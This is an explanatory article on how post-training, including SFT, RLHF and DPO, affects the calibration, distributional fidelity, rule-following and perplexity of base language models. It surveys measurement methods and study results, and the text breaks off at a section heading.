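# How preference tuning from human feedback changes the calibration and rule-following of base language models

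## What is a base model, and what does preference tuning do to it?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Most people never use one directly. The assistants they use began as base models and then went through further training, called post-training. One part of post-training, preference tuning, relies on judgments about which of two answers people would prefer. Preference tuning makes models far more useful, but researchers have also reported drawbacks, including that tuned models give overconfident answers and follow a task's stated rules or probabilities less closely.

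Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because it is extending what looks like a list of questions. A tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses this example and also compares two real outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush, but Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

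### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens to Agents*, 2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", the model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller probabilities to thousands of others. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

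During training, the model makes the same kind of prediction on text that people have already written, so the correct next token is always known. The penalty for each prediction, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, if that token was "participants", and about 3.5 if it was "students". Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens.

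This loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. Suppose 8% of sentences with this opening continue with "participants". A model that gives the word a 20% probability has a slightly lower loss on those sentences, but its loss on the other 92% rises by more in total, so it would do better with 8%. This is a reason to expect base models to be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right.

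The temperature setting changes the probabilities after the model has computed them and before the program draws a token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students". At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio grows to 7.1, and at 2 it shrinks to 1.6. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and no positive temperature changes the order of the candidates. Some developers have stopped offering the setting. Barolo notes that GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, has a control for the amount of reasoning instead.

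### The steps from text predictor to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classic recipe, which started from GPT-3, a base model, and produced a family of models called InstructGPT. The researchers developed it because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Later recipes have many more stages, but the original parts are still recognizable.

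Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes after pretraining. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 such prompts with their answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a narrow collection of text in which a helpful reply always follows a question, rather than on the web at large. It therefore still learns to match frequencies, but now the frequencies in the contractors' answers.

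Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, so comparisons are easy to collect. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the comparisons are also noisy.

OpenAI then trained a reward model on the comparisons. This is a second network, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number, *r(x, y)*. The usual way of connecting the number to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

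$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, the chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to people's actual choices. A reward model therefore estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another, not the probability that an answer is true.

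Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) reported that the best accuracy reward models usually reached on unseen comparisons was 60 to 75%. They warned that the reward model, the tuned model and the tests used to judge the result are separate, and that a rising reward need not mean a better model.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The SFT model generates answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person labels anything at this stage. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, goes by the name RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rafailov and colleagues write its objective as

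$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- *π_θ* is the model in training, with parameters *θ*, and *π_θ(y | x)* is the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*.
- *D* is the set of prompts. The first term is the average reward over prompts from *D* and answers that the model itself generates.
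- *r_φ* is the reward model. Its parameters *φ* stay fixed during this step.
- *π_ref* is the reference model, normally the SFT model as it stood before reinforcement learning began.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It averages the logarithm of *π_θ(y | x)* / *π_ref(y | x)* over the model's own answers.
- *β* sets the price of moving. A large *β* keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one lets it chase reward.

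For example, if the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and the model in training gives it 10% of the time, the ratio is 10. Its natural logarithm is 2.3, so the penalty lowers the reward by 2.3*β* each time the answer appears. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves variety and stops the model from settling on a single high-reward answer.

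Neither term in the RLHF objective measures whether the model's probabilities are accurate. Cross-entropy training penalizes a model for assigning a 20% probability to something that happens 8% of the time, but the RLHF objective compares the model's probabilities only with the reference model's, with a strength set by *β*. Ouyang and colleagues found a related problem when their models' scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They added a third term that rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text. The models they named InstructGPT include this term, so the standard example of RLHF was trained on a mixture of RLHF and pretraining objectives.

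Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra by Rafailov and colleagues, which shows that the best model under the RLHF objective determines its own reward function, so that the reward can be replaced by a ratio of probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \beta \ln \big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

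In this formula, *D* is the set of comparisons, *y_w* is the preferred answer, and *y_l* is the rejected one. The score *s(y)* stands in for the reward. It is positive when the model in training gives answer *y* more often than the reference model does, and negative when it gives *y* less often.

### Why an "instruct" model mixes several causes

Most models from 2025 and 2026 have also had a second kind of reinforcement learning, on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the cycle Lambert describes, developers sample several answers to each of many questions, shift the model towards the correct ones, and go through the same questions again, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. The reward doesn't depend on human preferences. For a mathematics problem, it can be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many developers drop the KL penalty here because a program that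 checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. Without the penalty, the model can move further from where it started.

When a company releases a base model and an "instruct" version of it, the differences between them reflect every stage of post-training. Those stages include SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and by 2026 often a final stage that merges several specialist models into one. A study that compares only the base and instruct models can show that post-training changed something, but not that tuning on human preferences caused the change.

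The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that only loosely matches the textbook one. The base model's late pretraining already included instruction data and worked reasoning. No human judged the answers in the preference pairs for the "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers. The preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen 3 model. The final stage combined checkable rewards with scores from another language model and had no KL penalty. Researchers cannot compare Qwen 3 32B with its base model in the same way, because its developer, Alibaba, has not released the base model.

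Comparing checkpoints from each training stage can show where a change arises. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

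| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO accounts for almost none of the loss of diversity in the Think version but a large share of it in the Instruct version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to the training data, since the Think version had learned from the reasoning of just two other models and had little diversity left to lose. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version began from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, so its figure of −38 includes a partial recovery. The results also cover only one family of small models, and they measure diversity, which is related to calibration but distinct from it.

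Other evidence suggests that some effects come from SFT. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. When the prompt stated how common AI texts were, the base models adjusted their answers less than the figure warranted, and most post-trained models adjusted theirs more than it warranted. In the two models with checkpoints for every stage, this change came with SFT, before any preference tuning. Simple classifiers identified the right answer from the models' internal states far more accurately than the models did in their replies. At least in this task, post-training seems to have changed how the models turn information into an answer more than whether their internal states contain that information.

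Preference tuning is more likely to be the cause of poor calibration on multiple-choice questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, report that base models are typically well calibrated and become poorly calibrated after training on preferences. Different training stages may cause different effects, so testing a claim about preference tuning requires comparing the tuned model with the model from the stage just before.

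### Two meanings of "rule-following"

In everyday usage, "rule-following" means doing what the user says. Post-training usually improves this a lot. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-size GPT-3 model 85% of the time, and that InstructGPT more often respected explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs.

Improvements in instruction-following do not always come from preference tuning. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO (the preference-tuning stage) and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. The score rose in the last stage, as expected, because that stage directly rewarded the model for satisfying constraints of this kind.

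Tuning may damage a different kind of rule-following, which is keeping to the rules of a game or to a pattern or distribution set by the task. If the prompt is the record of a chess game, the next move has to be legal. If the prompt describes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the model should assign "heads" a probability of 70%. Fidelity here means how closely the output matches such a standard, whether it comes from data, rules or the prompt.

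A model can follow an instruction in every reply and still get the distribution of replies badly wrong. If a user asks a hundred separate times for a random digit from 0 to 9, with no other text, and the model replies with just "7" sixty times, each of those replies follows the instruction, but each digit should have come up about ten times.

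## How are calibration and fidelity measured?

A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated. A model that gives a wrong answer 70% confidence may still be perfectly calibrated, because three in ten answers at that confidence should be wrong. It takes hundreds of questions to find out whether answers given 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the requirement as

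$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *Y* is the correct answer and *P̂* is the model's confidence. No finite test can check this exactly, since few answers share precisely the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, points below it mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. The basic diagram leaves out how many answers each bin holds, so an alarming point may rest on three questions.

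Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *B_m* is the set of answers in bin *m*, and *n* is the total number of answers. Suppose a base model and its tuned version answer the same 100 questions:

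| Model | Confidence | Questions | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Base | 60% | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Tuned | 95% | 100 | 75 | 0.20 |

Both models get 75 questions right, but the base model's ECE is 0 and the tuned model's is 0.20.

The two models also differ in log loss, which treats each confidence *p* as a forecast that the answer is right. The loss is −ln *p* if the answer is right and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is wrong. The average is about 0.50 nats for the base model and 0.79 for the tuned one (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The tuned model's 25 wrong answers have a loss of 3.0 nats each and make up 95% of its total loss.

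Lowering the tuned model's confidence to 75% on every question reduces its ECE to 0, but its log loss only falls to 0.56, which is still worse than the base model's. The base model does better because its confidence distinguishes questions it gets right 90% of the time from those it gets right 60% of the time. The tuned model's original log loss of 0.79 therefore consists of 0.23 of calibration error, which the best possible relabelling of its confidences would remove, and 0.56 of uncertainty that relabelling cannot remove. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of this split, which holds for any proper loss, meaning a scoring rule on which true probabilities do best on average.

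A model can therefore have zero ECE and still be useless. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 25% to each option of every four-option question, which is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than random guessing. For this reason, many researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.70 for the base model in the example and 0.50, which is chance level, for the tuned model.

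### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All of this presupposes a confidence for each answer, and a language model doesn't come with just one.

To measure a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D as the next token and rescale them to add up to one. Suppose a model gives 42% to "A", 18% to the other three letters together, and 40% to openings such as "The" or "Sure". Its rescaled confidence in A is 0.42/0.60, or 70%. This method takes little compute and needs no sampling, but it ignores the 40% chance that the model would begin its answer another way.

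Even here, there are two versions of ECE. One uses only the probability of the model's most probable letter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses the other, which counts the probabilities of all four options. If the tuned model in the example above had four options and spread its remaining 5% evenly over the other three, its ECE would be 0.20 in the first version and 0.10 in the second. Figures from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two just because they use different versions.

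Most questions are open-ended. A model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues instead sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used another language model for most of the grouping and simple text matching for many of the mathematics answers. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the question counts as right if that group's answer is right. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. By this measure, most base models were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step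 reasoning, and many tuned models were overconfident.

Taking a majority vote can make a model look underconfident. If a model gives the right answer in 60% of samples on every question, its majority answer is always right, so its semantic accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 60%, which counts as severe underconfidence. The same model would be perfectly calibrated if accuracy were measured on a single sampled answer to each question.

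The simplest method is to prompt the model for an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. The model generates this probability as text, so it may not match the token probabilities that produced the answer. A hybrid method, called P(True), is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to the token "True".

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues applied several of these methods to the same models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. These are the ECE values for Llama 3.1 8B. A chat template is the set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the tuned model's turn begins.

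| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer letter | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Tuned, chat template | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

With the chat template, which is its normal setting, the tuned model has an ECE of 0.17, 0.23 or 0.51, depending on the measurement method. The template makes calibration worse when measured from answer letters and better when measured with the other two methods.

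A model can also have a low ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.02 on P(True) and 0.46 on stated percentages. The test presented all four options in turn, so exactly one in four was correct. A model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, of 0.188. Gemma's Brier score was also 0.188, so its low ECE is almost no evidence that it could tell right options from wrong ones, or that it had knowledge it could not put into words.

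Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in small Qwen2.5 models. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068). But agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) because it separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well. After recalibration, the stated confidences mostly stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%. Before recalibration, they had almost no correlation (0.09) with the other signals.

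Stated confidence is also the hardest of these signals to compare across training stages. When Ghosh and colleagues asked a base model to choose among five confidence labels, it used essentially only the two extremes, "certain" and "no idea", so they had to abandon the planned comparison with its tuned version. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on a harder test with ten options per question, tuned models' stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence in their token probabilities. Answer letters and sampled answers are therefore safer evidence of what tuning does to a base model, but stated confidence still matters because it is all most users see.

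### Measuring fidelity to text, rules and distributions

Predicting ordinary text needs no notion of a right answer. Researchers give the model a passage that somebody else wrote and record the probability it assigned to each actual token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here *w_t* is token number *t*, and *N* is the number of tokens. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely candidates. Lower perplexity is better on text the model didn't generate. On the model's own output, low perplexity only means that the model is confident.

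Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 30 nats on a sentence, they predicted it equally well, but a model that splits it into 10 tokens has a perplexity of about 20, while one that splits it into 12 has a perplexity of about 12. A base model and its tuned version normally share a vocabulary, so this rarely affects comparisons between them.

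Rule-following can be measured objectively in board games because every move is either legal or illegal. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the legal rate as the share of positions for which a model proposes a legal move, and measures it on 1,000 positions from real games. The share of games a model completes without an illegal move is a much stricter measure. If 99% of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it completes a 40-move game without an illegal move only 67% of the time. If 98% are legal, the figure falls to 45%.

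The details of the test matter at least as much. Liu and colleagues gave most models a list of the legal moves, because the models could not play effectively without it, so the test measured how they chose from a list rather than whether they knew the rules. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a model can request the board and the legal moves, has three attempts at each valid action, and loses the game if it uses them up. Both teams count unreadable replies separately from illegal moves, which is important for chat models because a program may fail to read a legal move surrounded by commentary. Both also ran most models at low temperatures, 0.2 and 0.3, which hides illegal moves to which a model assigns a low but nonzero probability.

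When the prompt or the task sets a target distribution, the natural measure is the distance between that distribution and the model's. One such distance is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the earlier example, a model picks "7" in 60 of 100 requests for a random digit. If the other digits share the remaining replies equally, the distance from a uniform distribution is 0.5, meaning that half of the replies would have to change to make all ten digits equally common.

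KL divergence, which also appears in the RLHF objective, is more sensitive than total variation distance to outcomes that the model gives almost no probability. Suppose a coin should land heads 70% of the time. If a model gives heads a probability of 95%, the total variation distance is 0.25 and the KL divergence is 0.32 nats. At 99.9%, the distance rises only to 0.30, but the divergence rises to 1.46 nats. Two calibration scores correspond to these measures. ECE averages absolute gaps, like total variation distance, and the part of log loss that recalibration can remove is a KL divergence.

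Even if a source of digits is uniform, a sample of 100 digits from it will differ from uniform by chance, at an average distance of 0.12. Reading the probabilities directly from the model avoids this noise, and drawing many more samples reduces it.

### Where comparisons go wrong

A chat model from one company and a base model from another differ in size, data and vocabulary, so a gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of tuning. A change in accuracy alone can also change expected calibration error (ECE). A model that is 100% confident in everything has an ECE equal to its error rate, which is 0.50 if it gets half the questions right and 0.10 if it gets 90% right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes a drop in one model's calibration gap after reinforcement learning to higher accuracy and says the underlying problem remained.

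Prompts also complicate the comparison, because base and tuned models need different ones. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. A plain question may also understate a base model's ability. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of the base Gemma-2-9B model by 20 to 54 percentage points, though the test used only 50 questions from each source. Plain prompts may put tuned models at a disadvantage too, so *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which used one plain prompt for all its models, retested 21 tuned ones in their own chat formats.

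Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the preceding text can greatly change the token probability a single tuned model gives an answer. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. The answer's probability averaged 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced it. They tested five models on four datasets, and in 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt changed whether token probabilities or stated confidence had the lower ECE.

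One remedy is to test the tuned model both with and without its chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for six pairs of models. With answer letters and the same plain prompt for both versions, the tuned models' ECE was on average 0.13 higher than the base models', and the template added another 0.03. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that changes to the model matter more than the template, though the template accounts for a larger share of the increase in its counts. Among 22,267 factual questions, it counts 63 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence for the base Mistral-7B model, 864 for the tuned version with a plain prompt and 1,630 with its template. The paper's main comparison reports 97 for the same base model and 1,366 for the tuned version, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

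ECE also depends on the bins. Because it uses absolute gaps, random errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling, which inflates the score. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers 70% confidence each, the gap between its confidence and accuracy will average 0.11 by chance. With 1,000 answers, the gap will average about 0.01. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the size of this bias can differ between models, which could make equally well-calibrated models appear to differ. Very wide bins can instead make ECE too low. If a model gives half its answers 95% confidence and half 55%, and gets 75% of each half right, its ECE is 0.20 with ten bins and 0 with one.

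On large tests, binning is probably the smallest of these problems. Kim and Kang found that other ways of estimating ECE moved the gap between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the prompt moved it by 0.287. The rule for marking answers can also have a large effect. Switching to exact matches moved the gap by 0.181 under the bare prompt, but by only 0.005 under the prompt that had produced the answers. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) marked free-text answers by their overlap with a reference answer and found that the ranking of uncertainty measures depended on how much overlap counted as correct.

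Many of these measurements are impossible on closed models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) could use only methods that need at most the top 20 token scores, because its commercial model provided no more. Developers could publish the missing figures but rarely do. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

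The remaining mistake is to attribute to RLHF an effect of SFT, another training stage or the chat template. *Know When You're Wrong* made a carefully controlled comparison of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, using identical data and the same starting model, but that model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. The results are therefore informative about repairing a tuned model, but much less so about how each method changes a base model.

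A clean comparison needs checkpoints of the same model saved after every training stage. Researchers should test each checkpoint with both a shared prompt and the prompt that suits it best, chosen on separate questions, to distinguish changes in the model from effects of the prompt format. Nakkiran and colleagues come fairly close by comparing the Mistral-7B base model with a version after SFT and another after SFT and DPO, all given prompts with five worked examples. The Olmo 3 checkpoints allow the same approach with more stages, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has used them to track how well models explain their own behavior.

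## Does a tuned model still predict ordinary text as well as its base model?

A tuned model usually predicts ordinary text less well than its base model. Tuning raises perplexity on news, encyclopedia articles, Reddit comments and most other human-written text, often by a third or more. Some decline is expected, because post-training optimizes for something other than prediction. It is more surprising that tuned models also get worse at predicting chat transcripts, and that they predict their own output with extremely high confidence.

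### The 2024 test

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with tuned models built on them. The tuned Llama 2 models were Meta's Llama 2 Chat and the Allen Institute's Tulu 2. The tuned OLMo model was the family's RLHF version.

The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of text the researchers tested. Three were typical pretraining material: Wikipedia, a large web crawl and scientific preprints. The researchers also included BBC stories and preprints published after the models were finished, in case a base model does well only because it has seen the text before. The other four resembled the data used in tuning, with one set of instructions and answers and three sets of conversations with AI assistants.

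A model tuned for chat can be bad at predicting chat transcripts. Suppose half the answers in a set of transcripts open with a greeting and half go straight to the point. A model tuned on feedback from raters who dislike greetings might give the direct opening a probability of 98%. Its average loss on the choice of opening is then 1.97 nats, against 0.69 for a model that gives each opening 50%. The tuned model predicts these transcripts less accurately, even though it may well write better answers.

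Li and colleagues then trained both the base and the tuned models further on text from each collection. The tuned models still didn't catch up, even on chat data. A little more training therefore probably wouldn't reverse the loss, but the experiment doesn't show that the loss is permanent, because longer training might close the gap.

They also checked whether tuning had worsened the models' ranking of next words, which changing the temperature can't fix, or had only distorted the probabilities. In the Shannon game, a model works down its ranked list of candidates, and the score is the number of wrong guesses before it reaches the right word. On story passages with the last word missing, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 made an average of 7.6 wrong guesses before tuning and 10.0 after. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 6.2 to 8.6.

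### Very confident, but mostly about its own text

Li and colleagues also compared how the models spread their probability across possible next tokens. When a tuned model continued its own text, its top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models the average was well below 0.7, whether the text came from people or from the model.

On human-written text, the tuned models were, if anything, slightly less certain than the base models, as measured by the number of tokens with a probability above 10⁻⁸. If all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary had exactly that probability, they would together hold 0.03% of the total, so the measure describes the far tail of the distribution and has little to do with how much probability the model gives its top token. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning simply sharpens every prediction. The tuned models seem to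 be confident mainly when they are continuing text they generated themselves.

To see what those paths look like, the researchers gave Llama 2 models 80 short prompts and drew 100 answers to each. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share *p*. Tuned models give less varied answers than base models at the same *p*, so the researchers set *p* to 0.9 for the tuned models and 0.7 for the base models, which made the variety of short phrases roughly equal. In the 70-billion-parameter models, 44% of the tuned model's four-token sequences were unique, against 49% of the base model's.

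Long phrases still recurred far more often in the tuned models' answers. The most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the answers on average, and about a quarter of the answers shared a phrase of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. Li and colleagues aligned the 100 answers with a program that biologists use for DNA and protein sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that occupied the same place in at least 20 of the answers. When asked to compare Python with JavaScript, the tuned model repeated several anchor spans word for word and in the same order, with varying text between them. The base model's answers to a question about gene editing had no anchor spans.

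Li and colleagues interpret the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint for a long answer. They tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts upcoming tokens from a model's internal state. The probe used the 28th of 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and predicted tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. It was more accurate when the tuned model processed its own text than when the base model processed its own.

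That is weak evidence of planning. Repetitive text is easier for any probe to predict, and Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the tuned model's more predictable output. The base model's internal states were also better at predicting the tuned model's text than the reverse, which fits a simpler account in which the tuned model writes a narrower selection of what its base model could have written. The anchor spans are well supported as a description of the tuned model's output. Li and colleagues also argue that a model has to narrow itself in this way to act well, which is a separate question.

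The study also does not isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the tuned models had been through SFT and learned a chat format too, and there was no SFT-only version to compare them with.

### Later models

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, measured the perplexity of one of the same pairs. On about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, papers and encyclopedia articles, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity per word of 9.9 before tuning and 13.9 after. For OLMo 2, it rose from 9.8 to 12.8 after DPO. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered perplexity by only about 1 in either family, so tuning raised perplexity around three or four times as much as nearly doubling the size lowered it. However, the tuned models predicted some groups of words better than the base models did, mostly in dialogue and conversation.

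Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, tested newer pairs on human dialogue. The models had to predict a person's next turn in Reddit threads, chats with AI systems, and conversations about bookings and travel plans. Kang and colleagues then scored the models' own versions of those turns as well. If a model's distribution matched the human one, the two perplexities would be equal on average. These are the results for Reddit:

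| Model | Human text, base | Human text, tuned | Own text, base | Own text, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

The base models predicted human comments somewhat better than their own. After tuning, all four models predicted their own comments better, as Li and colleagues had found with Llama 2. Across six pairs of base and tuned models and five collections, the tuned model predicted the human turn worse in all 30 comparisons, with increases in prediction error ranging from 4% to about fifteenfold.

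The direction of the differences is convincing, but their sizes don't isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned models were instructed to play a user while the base models received only the transcript. Qwen3 models also normally reason before they reply, which may explain part of their very high perplexity on replies that start without any reasoning.

Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, avoided the role-playing by testing language models on plain documents. They measured how well the models compress text, which is equivalent to measuring log loss, since a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. Post-training made compression worse, and more so in recent models. Their most useful case is Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model with two released base versions, one of which had instruction data mixed into its pretraining. Their score divides the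 compression gain by a term for the amount of computation, which is the same for all the Seed-OSS versions, so the scores can be converted back into perplexity. The instruction data raised perplexity by about 0.1%, while the released Instruct version's perplexity was about 50% higher than the base model's.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to advanced reinforcement learning, but they only infer this. The Instruct version went through all of post-training, and mixing a little instruction data into trillions of other tokens is a much milder intervention than a final stage of instruction data alone. Some of the 50% may also come from sharpening alone. When they lowered the temperature of the base model Qwen3 8B from 1 to 0.7, its perplexity on human text rose by 23%. Remeasuring tuned models at higher temperatures would show how much of their loss comes from sharpening.

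### Which stage is responsible?

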